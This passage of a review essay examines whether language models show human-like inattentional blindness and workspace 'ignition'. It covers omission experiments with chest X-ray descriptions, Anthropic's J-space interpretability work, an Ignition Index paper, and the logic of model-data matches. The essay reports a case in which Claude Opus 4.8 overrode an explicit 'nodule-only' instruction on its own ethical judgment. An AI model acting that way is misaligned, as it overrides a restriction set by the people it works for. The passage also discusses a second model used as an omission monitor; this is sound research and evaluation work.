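All four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time under the open instruction, but never when told to report only the nodule. The results for the disc were similar to those for the star, and both GPT models had a reporting rate of zero while counting ribs.

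Shin also showed the models images without a star or disc. While counting ribs, they never claimed to see an artificial object. With the open instruction, GPT-4o claimed to see one in 36 per cent of these images, so part of its 96 per cent may reflect a tendency to report an object whether or not one is present. The other models made fewer of these errors. A later check found that the 12 images included two duplicates and two pictures that were not X-rays, but excluding them changed the results little. The judges had read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. In a repeat of the nodule work-up three weeks later, with full answers, the two GPT models mentioned the finding about 20 per cent of the time. The omissions are therefore real, but the lowest rates may be slightly too low.

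Shin tested three larger models on 24 of the written descriptions. The dangerous finding never appeared in GPT-5's answers under either narrow instruction, but GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning, which left only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up instruction and 21 for the nodule-only instruction. The finding appeared in at most 9 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but in 83 to 96 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude's rate was still 96 per cent when the instruction forbade any other finding and counted a mention as a failure.

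The effect was also weaker in descriptions of driving scenes with hazards such as a child entering the road. When asked only for the status of the car in front, the four original models mentioned the hazard 58 to 97 per cent of the time. When told to report nothing else, they still mentioned it 8 to 33 per cent of the time.

### The instruction-following objection

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. A model told to mention only the nodule is following that instruction when it omits a collapsed lung, so the omission doesn't show whether the model detected the collapse.

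Shin replies that instructions cause the omission in people too. Viewers miss the gorilla because the experimenter told them to count passes. Shin also cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. On this view, an instruction determines what a person or a model treats as relevant, and following it produces the effect.

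The reply does not account for the fact that viewers were told to count passes, but not to keep quiet about anything else. They were free to mention the gorilla when asked, and many still reported nothing. The nodule-only instruction, however, restricts what the model may say. A person who noticed the gorilla but obeyed an order not to mention it would not be inattentionally blind.

The objection is weaker for the rib-counting task and the nodule work-up, because neither instruction forbids the model to mention other things. Even so, someone who asks for a rib count may want only a number, and a model can leave out a star because it seems irrelevant. In one answer, Opus 4.8 flagged "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request", which shows that a model can register a finding and then consider whether to mention it. Other models might have registered the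 finding too and left it out.

In another experiment that supports this interpretation, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from none to three. The models always reported the dangerous finding when there were no questions and almost never when there was one. With three, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it 88 per cent of the time, while the GPT models still never did. The average answer grew from 189 characters with one question to 1,046 with three. Extra work makes people miss more, as it did when viewers of the basketball video had to keep two counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 omitted the finding less often with three questions than with one, so a shortage of attention probably does not explain its omissions.

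Shin largely agrees about the mechanism, attributing the omissions to how much the model commits to reporting, not to a human-like bottleneck. The remaining disagreement is about whether the comparison with people is justified. Shin also calls the match quantitative, because about half of viewers miss the gorilla and the models omitted the star on 46 to 100 per cent of rib-counting trials. But that range is too wide to support a close match, and the rate for people also changes with the task.

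The results matter for safety whichever view is right. The models completed the nodule work-up in 91 per cent of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test of that task alone, even though they left out a life-threatening finding.

Evidence also suggests that models can avoid missing objects in crowded displays when the task covers all of them. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.5 counted the letter T in displays with varying numbers of other items. People who have found one target often miss later ones, so a human-like searcher should count too few as the display fills up. The models showed no sign of undercounting and instead generated more reasoning text before answering. On the most crowded displays, GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per trial. The experiment included no human participants, so the comparison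 relies on earlier findings about search. But the results suggest that these models can respond to a heavier load by doing more processing, which people cannot do when a display lasts a fifth of a second.

### Asking the model afterwards

In human experiments, the question comes after the display has gone, so people have to answer from what they took in and remembered. In the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual picked the correct side for the extra line more often than chance. They had therefore retained some information about the line.

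Shin's experiments include no such question. The open instruction was a new query with the same image, so it resembles showing the video to a new viewer who has been warned to look for anything odd. It shows that the model can report the star, but not what the model did with the star while counting ribs. One advantage of new queries is that a model without memory of earlier ones can receive the same image under both instructions, whereas a person can be surprised only once. Shin could therefore restrict the count of omissions to items that the same model had reported under the open instruction.

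The nearest thing to a follow-up was a check by a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It looked for omissions by comparing the original descriptions with reports in which GPT-4o mini had left out the dangerous finding. It recovered the finding in all 24 cases, and raised a false alert in 12 per cent of 24 similar cases with no dangerous finding. The check could be a useful safeguard, but it shows only that the finding was in the description, not that GPT-4o mini had registered it.

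If an experimenter asked the same model "Was there anything else in the image?" in the same conversation, the image would still be available, and the model could search it again with the question in mind. Reporting the star would then show that the model could find it once asked, much as viewers could if the experimenter replayed the video. A denial would be more informative, because the model would have missed the star even with the image available and a reason to look.

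The order of the image and the instruction also matters. In a common design for such models, a separate program converts the image into lists of numbers, and the language model then processes the image and the instruction in sequence, with each part drawing only on what came before it. If the image comes first, the instruction cannot change how the model represents it. The star would be represented just as strongly whether the model was about to count ribs or describe everything, and any loss would occur later, as the model forms its answer. In the network by Salehi and colleagues, by contrast, the cue changes the strength of the visual signals themselves. Commercial models may differ from the common design, but comparing the two orders would be simple.

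Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise a similar question in *Senses Wide Shut* about models that process video, sound and text together. They ask whether such a model fails in perception or in action when it accepts a question that contradicts the video or sound. They call the problem a "representation–action gap".

A test closer to the human one would remove the image and the model's stored representation of it after the rib count, but keep the internal activity from the model's own answer. The experimenter would then ask whether the star had been over the left or the right lung. Shin's images already vary the side, and images without a star would show how often the model answers "yes" when asked if there was one. If the model picked the correct side more often than chance, information about the star must have entered the processing that produced the rib count. If it did no better than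 chance, it might have failed to register the star while counting, or registered it but not carried the information forward. Experiments on people face the same ambiguity between failing to see something and forgetting it, but in a model researchers can examine the activity during the count.

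## Ignition-like transitions inside language models

Researchers can record all of a language model's internal activity as it runs, which nobody can do with a brain. In 2026, a team at Anthropic and, separately, Saman Rahbar used such recordings to look for ignition.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a fixed series of layers. Each layer calculates a change and adds it to the vector, which gradually carries more information about the context. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. The model's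 output can be fed back in as new text, but within a single pass signals never return to an earlier layer, so there is no feedback loop of the kind that sustains ignition in the brain.

### The J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from report. They searched Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for activity that makes it more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change to the vector h in layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

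J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Combining J_ℓ with the model's final conversion into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging favours directions that promote a word in many contexts over those that promote it in only one kind of sentence. Given a vector, the lens ranks the words that the vector tends to make the model say. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

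Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The lens shows little of interest in the first third. Between about layers 38 and 92, which the researchers call the workspace, it shows words related to the model's current task, including words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next token.

Information in the J-space fits the definition of access fairly well. In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The model had silently chosen soccer, but it answered "rugby" when they swapped the "soccer" direction for "rugby". The researchers also split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per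 cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

The J-space also affects reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model must say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage makes it name the wrong language, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses information about the language in both tasks but takes it from the J-space only when naming the language. Anthropic adds that these results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

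These results concern what happens to information once it is in the J-space. Ignition concerns how it gets there.

### A word that is partly France and partly China

To test for ignition, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was a mixture of two country names. They took ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two embeddings:

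mixture = (1 − α) × e_B + α × e_A

At α = 0 the model receives country B, and at α = 1 it receives country A. In between, it receives a vector that matches no word in its vocabulary. The researchers tested 16 pairs of countries in each of 40 sentences, for 640 combinations. For each combination, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the vector at the country's position in every layer.

They then measured how far the vector had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A, in the same sentence and layer. In symbols,

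share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

so the share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. This measure does not involve the J-lens and so cannot inherit its errors.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, where the other measures place the start of the workspace, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at a threshold value of α. The increase in α needed to raise the share from 10 to 90 per cent fell steeply between layers 21 and 42. The transition in the J-space part, measured separately, was somewhat narrower than in the remaining activity and reached its minimum width in an earlier layer.

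The lens readings changed in a similar way. In the first layers, neither country ranked high. A few layers later, the country appeared only when the input was clear. By layer 38, at least one of the two ranked high even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

An average could look smooth even if responses to individual sentences were sharp, or the reverse. The researchers therefore found the most ambiguous α for each pair and looked at the shares for individual sentences. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5, as expected from the input. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many of those for the remaining activity were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, both had split, the J-space part more cleanly.

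This is much better evidence than a steep curve of answers, because the share could have taken intermediate values, and in early layers it did. But the two groups add less evidence than they seem to, because a sharp transition and some variation between sentences are enough to produce them. In the human vowel experiment, responses to the same vowel at the same loudness varied from trial to trial. Here, the trials were different sentences, each with its own threshold. Suppose these thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each transition takes up 0.8 of the range of α, nearly all sentences have a share between 0.1 and 0.9 at the average threshold. If it takes up 0.05, only 20 per cent do, and the rest form two groups. Researchers could test for bistability more directly by pushing the vector slightly towards the other country in a middle layer and checking whether later layers push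 it back.

The country experiment also tests a choice between two strong signals, and the model always represents some country. Masking experiments instead test whether a weak signal is perceived at all. A mixture of a country name and a meaningless vector would be closer to a masked digit, because the model could then fail to represent any country.

### How much fits, and what it costs

If the J-space is a workspace, its capacity should be small. To estimate that capacity, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the model's vectors with more and more J-lens directions until adding another improved the approximation less than a random direction would. They typically reached this point at about 25 directions, which together accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance.

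Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas because related words appear together. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many ranked among the top 25 lens words at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in at least one workspace layer, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all of them appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. When the list moved on to another category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

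This resembles a narrow workspace that holds one topic at a time, but losing a word from the J-space has milder consequences than missing T2 in an attentional blink. The model can still attend to every earlier token, so it can retrieve the word if a later question requires it, whereas a person who misses T2 cannot look at the stream again.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model two mental tasks while it copied an unrelated sentence. When it had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, both topics appeared in the lens at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When it had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two tasks overlapped less often than chance. At tokens where one appeared in the lens, the other appeared 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a shuffled control. The answer to the calculation reached the top five lens words somewhere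 in the response on 95 per cent of trials when the calculation was the only mental task, and on 72 per cent when the model also had to think about fruit.

The interference between the two tasks is modest and concerns the answer's appearance in the lens, not whether the model could state it. The tasks seem to alternate, which slightly resembles the queue in the router model of Zylberberg and colleagues. But the experiment cannot produce an attentional blink curve because it has no first and second target separated by a lag.

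Gurnee and colleagues found some competition for the J-space but write that it is "unclear whether this mirrors the sharp, competitive 'ignition'" of the brain. They also have not identified the mechanism that brings a representation into the J-space.

### The tests proposed by the theory's authors

Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, to comment on a draft. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space a landmark finding and hold that conscious access consists only of entry into a workspace, but they conclude that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

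One experiment has been proposed as decisive. Researchers would show an image at many levels of contrast to a model that accepts pictures. The response in the early layers should grow steadily with contrast, while the J-space should stay empty until contrast reaches a threshold and then switch on abruptly. A second experiment would hold the image at that threshold and check whether responses across runs fall into two groups. A third would test whether one content keeps another out of the J-space.

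Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team in May and June 2026, and later added notes on new results. They also proposed several tests from research on people and animals. Some of the experiments described above were a response to these suggestions.

| Proposed test | What it would show | Results they report |
|---|---|---|
| Image at graded contrast | Sudden entry of a weak signal | None |
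| Stimulus at threshold | Two groups of responses | Partial, from the mixed country names |
| Two contents at once | Competition for entry | Moderate cost for the sum |
| Local-global test | Use of a rule that spans a whole sequence | None |
| Trace conditioning | Linking two items across a gap | Preliminary, positive |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Control over an automatic response | Positive |
| Error monitoring | Representation of one's own mistakes | Partial |

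The local-global test uses sequences such as AAAAB. The final B is surprising after four As, but predictable once the whole sequence is familiar. The brain can register the surprise even in sleep or coma, but according to Dehaene and Naccache, predicting the B from the whole sequence depends on consciousness.

In the language-model version of trace conditioning, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space contents impairs completion when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

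For the exclusion test, Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to fail when it had to avoid France. Removing it from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early representation therefore seems to help the model hold back an obvious answer, which people also find difficult when they are unaware of the stimulus.

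These last results support flexible control, which is part of access, but they do not concern sudden entry. The evidence for sudden entry still comes mainly from the mixed country names. The contrast experiment would be more informative because it varies the strength of a single signal.

### What the lens may miss

Anthropic published this commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of them, the consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning. The next is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the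 full structure of a global workspace, with specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the weakest claim and suggestive evidence for a unified stream. They point out that the J-lens selects directions by their influence on later words. That makes it less surprising that these directions affect many parts of the model, and each could do so by a different route. Representations with separate routes need not share a threshold for ignition or compete for a common resource.

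They also question the capacity estimates. The lens has one direction per token, so it can count "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien" separately, and it can miss a concept such as "sheepdog" that may not have its own token. If the model has a true workspace, the J-space probably overlaps with it only partly. Some activity that the lens places outside the J-space, such as the part that became bimodal later in the country experiment, could then belong to the workspace.

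The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. With two junior researchers, Nanda built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. Swapping words in its J-space weakly shifted the model's verbal reports in the expected direction. Its layers divided visibly into bands, though less cleanly than in Claude, and it had moderate success at holding a topic in mind on request. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda does not list the ambiguity experiment among those replicated.

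In one of the Qwen results, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate country in questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. This suggests another reason some swaps succeed, which is that "France" and "Paris" may have similar directions, so changing one partly changes the other. Nanda thinks this overlap does not explain the Claude results, where swapping the intermediate worked better in the workspace layers. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

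### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to reduce ignition to a single number that could be compared across models. The method uses linear probes, simple programs that learn to read one piece of information from a layer's vectors, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A probe's accuracy usually rises from layer to layer. Rahbar fitted this rise with the same sigmoid formula that describes a masking curve, replacing the SOA with the layer. The Ignition Index, β, is the steepness of the fitted curve.

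Rahbar tested 12 models on seven language tasks and weakened the signal by randomly replacing words with a blank token. There were six levels of replacement, from an intact sentence to a fully blank one. The experiment produced 504 fits.

Nine of the models were ordinary transformers, which Rahbar calls feedforward. Another, Huginn, was a recurrent transformer, which passes its vectors through the same block of layers many times. The other two were versions of Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. Rahbar expected Mamba to score lowest because it lacks attention's ability to send information from any earlier token to any later one.

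| Type of model | Average index | Average without capped fits |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward (9 models) | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Recurrent (Huginn) | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| State-space (2 models) | 68.7 | 36.4 |

The last column is needed because β can grow without limit when accuracy jumps between two neighbouring layers. Rahbar capped it at 300, and 116 fits, or 23 per cent, reached the cap. Most of these came from heavily blanked sentences, where accuracy was close to chance and there was little signal to fit. Excluding the capped fits raises the ratio between feedforward and state-space models from 1.9 to 2.1, so the cap did not create the difference.

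The size of the scores is a more serious problem. By Rahbar's formula, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 of a layer for a β of 130 and 0.06 for 68.7. But the probes measure accuracy only at whole layers. Even with a β of 10, almost 99 per cent of the rise happens from one layer to the next if the midpoint is halfway between them, so the data cannot distinguish 69 from 130. If depth instead runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's graphs, the two widths are 3 and 6 per cent of the network, or a few layers at most. Either way, a score of 69 would mean a very abrupt rise, yet Rahbar describes Mamba's accuracy as rising almost in a straight line. The averages probably combine many flat curves with a few extreme fits.

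The scores of individual models do not divide neatly by type. The smallest ordinary transformer, Pythia 70M, scored 60.5, below both Mamba models, which scored 78.9 and 111.5. The state-space average of 68.7 conflicts with the two Mamba scores because it is lower than both. Rahbar explains that the averages for each type use individual fits, not the models' scores, but even a weighted average would fall between the two scores, so the figures must come from different sets of fits.

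The reported significance of the difference (p < 10⁻¹³) assumes that the fits are independent, although dozens come from the same model. In a ranking of the nine feedforward and two Mamba models by score, the Mamba models are second and fourth from the bottom. Two models picked at random would rank as low or lower in 6 of 55 cases, or 11 per cent.

As a control, Rahbar trained the probes on shuffled labels, and the average index across 11 models fell from 113.1 to 11.8. This shows that the probes were decoding real information about language, but any information that becomes readable within a few layers would pass the same test, whether or not it arrived by ignition. The comparison also used intact sentences, so it does not validate the capped fits from heavily blanked ones.

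Rahbar had registered four predictions before collecting the data, and they mostly failed:

- The recurrent model should have had the highest index, because its repeated processing most resembles feedback, but it scored below the feedforward average.
- Larger models should have had sharper transitions than smaller ones of the same family. In each family with more than two sizes, the index peaked at a middle size, and in the other two the larger model scored lower.
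- Stronger signals should have produced sharper transitions, but several models had their highest scores when most words were blank.
- During training, the index should have jumped when the model learned to continue repeated patterns, at about step 2,000. In one model it jumped at step 256, and in a larger one there was no clear jump.

After the first prediction failed, Rahbar measured Huginn's accuracy after each repetition of its block instead of across its depth, and the index rose to 234.8. This may be the better measure for a recurrent model, but Rahbar chose it after the failure, so the result is a new hypothesis rather than a confirmation.

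### Steepness across layers and steepness against signal strength

Rahbar describes the index as analogous to the curve that Del Cul and colleagues measured in people. The formulas have the same shape but different quantities on the horizontal axis. The masking experiment varies the strength of the signal and examines the response at a given time, whereas Rahbar's fits keep the strength fixed and vary the layer.

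A response can be abrupt across layers but gradual across signal strengths, or the reverse. For example, a network's response might be zero up to layer 10 and equal to the signal strength from layer 11 onwards. This response appears suddenly between layers but has no threshold in signal strength, since a signal of 0.4 produces a response of 0.4 and a signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.5. Another network's response could be zero for any signal below 0.5 and, for stronger signals, grow by the same amount in each layer. This network has a perfect threshold, but its Ignition Index would be low because the response grows gradually across layers.

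The index therefore cannot detect the nonlinear threshold that the workspace theory predicts. Rahbar's experiment did vary signal strength, so one could fit accuracy against it separately in early and late layers, but the averages could still be misleading. If a task depends on a single word, blanking words at random removes that word from some sentences and not others. Average accuracy falls linearly as the share of blanks rises, even if the model's response to each sentence is all-or-none. The experiment with mixed country names avoids both problems because Gurnee and colleagues varied the input itself and measured the response to each sentence in every layer.

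Both papers use layers as a stand-in for time. This is reasonable up to a point, because deep feedforward networks can imitate recurrent ones, as in the vision networks. Dehaene and Naccache also think depth could substitute for the brain's dynamics. But Rahbar accepts that layers capture depth of computation, not reverberating activity.

Two differences between transformers and brains matter especially for ignition. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own connections, so a sudden change at layer 38 could come from something that only that layer does, whereas in the brain the same circuits keep interacting as activity builds up. Persistence is also weaker evidence in a transformer. Brain activity fades unless something sustains it, so activity that lasts hundreds of milliseconds suggests a feedback loop. A transformer's layers add to the vector they receive, so information stays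 in it by default until a later layer cancels or outweighs it. Huginn would be a better subject for such tests because it applies the same connections repeatedly.

### Would any deep network do this?

The sharp switch between two countries might come from depth alone. A network that has to end up with one answer or another benefits from exaggerating small differences, and many layers that each do this slightly can have a large combined effect. As an illustration, let p be the share of country A in the representation, and let every layer change it to

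p′ = 3p² − 2p³

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other value slightly towards the nearer end. A share of 0.55 becomes 0.57 after one layer, 0.66 after three, 0.83 after five and 0.999 after eight. A share of 0.45 falls to 0.001 after eight layers. The response to the mixture is smooth in early layers and almost all-or-none in late ones, even though the network has only one variable and nothing to broadcast. If the network repeated one layer instead of stacking eight, the same equation would describe a bistable recurrent system. Depth can therefore reproduce the sharpening part of ignition quite well, so sharpening is weak evidence for a workspace.

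Findings from real models suggest the same. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues in which middle-layer representations stay nearly constant as the input changes gradually, then switch at a sharp boundary. In the country experiment, activity outside the J-space also became sharp and bimodal, but somewhat later. A workspace theorist could explain the delay by saying the winning country first enters the J-space and then spreads to the rest of the network. But the J-space part may also look sharper because it contains less unrelated activity.

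One control would be to show gradual blends of two objects to a deep image classifier with no known workspace and measure the share in every layer, as in the country experiment. If the share also changed from smooth to bimodal about a third of the way through the network, this would be a signature that many models reproduce without the mechanism it was meant to reveal. Testing an untrained transformer could show how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone.

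A more specific control would use the same language model and the same ambiguous input, and change only the task. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that the task can determine whether a property enters the J-space. The word "past" appeared in the lens when the model had to name the tense of a passage, but not when it only had to continue the passage, even though it used the past tense correctly. Researchers could blend past and present forms of a verb and give the model each of these tasks. If the sharp switch comes from entry into a workspace, it should be present when the model names the tense and weaker or absent when it only continues the text. If the switch is a general effect of depth, it should be equally sharp in both tasks.

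## What a match between model and data confirms

If depth alone can make a language model's response abrupt, an abrupt response is weak evidence of a workspace. The same problem affects every simulation of conscious access, because a network can behave like a person for different reasons. A match between their behavior could support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the network's mechanism can produce the effect. A stronger claim is that the human brain uses the same mechanism. The strongest is that any brain or program with that mechanism has conscious access.

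### What a simulation can support

A simulation on its own can show only that a mechanism can produce an effect. This is still useful, because a theory stated in words may not work when somebody builds it. The 2003 workspace network showed that long-range feedback and strong inhibition can block a second target while hardly changing the early response to it, but the same mechanism did not reproduce lag-1 sparing. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, recommends very small models for this kind of work. They make it easier to see what a theory implies and whether its parts are consistent.

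To show that the brain uses the mechanism, researchers need evidence that would be unlikely if the brain worked another way. The attentional blink curve doesn't meet this standard, because a gate on memory, a pause in noradrenaline release and a letter detector that responds more weakly after use all produce it too.

Whether anything with the mechanism has access depends on what "the mechanism" includes. If it includes delivering information to systems that report, reason and choose actions, then anything with the mechanism has access by definition, and no simulation is needed to prove it. If it includes only ignition, a system can have the mechanism without having access. The single self-exciting unit described earlier ignites, but it has nothing to reason with and no content to report.

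### How far a match should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory after a match:

P(theory | match) = P(match | theory) × P(theory) / P(match)

P(match) = P(match | theory) × P(theory) + P(match | not theory) × (1 − P(theory))

How strongly a match between model and data supports a theory depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Suppose somebody gives the workspace theory a probability of 0.30 before seeing a simulation. If a match has a probability of 0.9 when the theory is true and 0.8 when it is false, the ratio is 1.125 and the new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or 0.33. If the match has a probability of only 0.1 when the theory is false, the ratio is 9 and the new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79, even though the model and the data could look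 exactly the same as in the first case.

| Chance of a match if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The top row describes a signature that many models reproduce, including models without the mechanism it was meant to reveal. Matching such a signature raises belief by 0.03, but failing to match it lowers belief by 0.12, so signatures of this kind are better for eliminating models than for supporting them.

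Matching more signatures that are easy to reproduce adds only modest support. Five independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability from 0.30 to only 0.44. In practice, such matches are not independent. A model with a noisy threshold will probably produce an S-shaped masking curve, more hits with stronger stimuli and some false alarms, so counting these as three successes counts the same threshold three times.

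The chance of a match if the theory is false depends on the alternatives. Suppose the attentional blink has only three possible explanations: a workspace, with a probability of 0.30; a memory gate, with 0.40; and a pause in noradrenaline release, with 0.30. A blank after the first target makes the blink smaller in people. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 under either the workspace or the gate, and 0.1 under the pause, which predicts the opposite. The probability of the workspace then rises to 0.41 and that of the gate to 0.55, while that of the pause falls to 0.05. The finding supports the workspace only by weakening the pause explanation, and the ratio of workspace to gate stays at 3 to 4.

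These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often false theories yield matching models. But models based on rival theories also reproduce the basic attentional blink curve, which is evidence that false theories often yield models that match it.

### What a good fit leaves unknown

A modeller who can adjust a model until it matches will usually get a match, true theory or not. Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that a close fit omits three things a reader needs to know:

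- how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have fitted
- how variable the data are, and so how firmly they rule out those results
- how likely other results were, since the theory might have fitted anything that could plausibly have happened

They concluded that without this information, a reader cannot tell how much the fit should increase belief in the theory. They also reported finding no case in the history of psychology where a theory supported mainly by good fits led to demonstrable progress.

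Masking research illustrates all three. The simple calculation in which a target's trace blocks the mask can produce both U-shaped and rising curves, so it could fit almost anyone's data. Individuals' curves vary so much that the average U-shaped curve only loosely constrains a model of any one person. The object-substitution model closely fitted a central finding that later researchers could not reproduce.

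Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what a theory rules out, checking how firmly the results fall within those limits, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have fallen outside them. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, similarly argues that a fit is persuasive if the theory could plausibly have failed the test.

This criticism applies to some models of access more than others. The 2003 network was never fitted to the human blink curve, and its blink came too early. The linear threshold model matched the data more closely, but its match is less surprising because five parameters were chosen to fit eight points.

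### From similarity to mechanism

Even a network with no fitted parameters could match people for the wrong reasons. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine how researchers move from similarity to mechanism. They reconstruct a common line of reasoning as follows:

1. If a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do.
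2. This model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows, but Guest and Martin reject the opening premise and doubt that researchers really believe it. Anyone who believed it would also have to accept that a model that does not do what people do cannot correlate with human data. Yet when an image-recognition network makes a bizarre mistake, such as labelling a panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that people cannot see, researchers say that the network needs better training or a different design, not that its output fails to correlate with human data.

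It is defensible to assume that if a model does what people do, its output will correlate with human data. But this premise doesn't make the reverse true, so a correlation doesn't prove that the model does what people do. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same and show the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Someone who studied the chip would learn nothing about the gears. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the fact that different mechanisms can perform the same function.

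One reply is that scientists rarely claim deductive proof. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* argues that affirming the consequent is invalid as deduction, but that learning from experience is inductive. For example, a wet street makes it more likely that it has rained. Guest and Martin accept that the reasoning they criticise involves induction, but they hold that probabilistic arguments also need a true premise about how the model and the brain are related.

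The two positions are closer than they seem. Both clocks would almost certainly show the right time, so the likelihood ratio for that observation is about 1, and it provides almost no evidence about the mechanism inside. Ticking would be evidence of clockwork, because clockwork makes it much more likely. Similarly, reproducing the S-shaped curve provides little evidence about the mechanism of conscious access, and reproducing the spread of brain activity from trial to trial provides a little more.

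If a model that works as people do must match their data, a mismatch counts against the model. But every test also relies on assumptions outside the core theory, and researchers can usually blame one of those instead. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, consider an experiment in which coffee makes people worse at a game meant to measure alertness. Coffee could still make people alert, since the game may be a bad measure and some people may have become jittery. Similarly, the researchers who built the 2003 network blamed its early blink partly on signal delays taken from monkeys. This is reasonable, but if they can always blame the delays, a failed timing test will rarely count against the theory.

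Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, trace many of psychology's difficulties to weak logical links between theories and their tests. They argue that some research only searches for effects that would support a theory, when the theory doesn't strongly imply any particular effect. Lag-1 sparing shows how weak the link can be for workspace theory. The 2003 network and the LIDA software agent are both workspace models, but only LIDA shows lag-1 sparing. The verbal theory doesn't imply either result, so neither result tests it.

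### Advance predictions, shared parameters and anatomy

Defenders of the workspace models can point to evidence that is harder to obtain by adjustment than a fitted curve.

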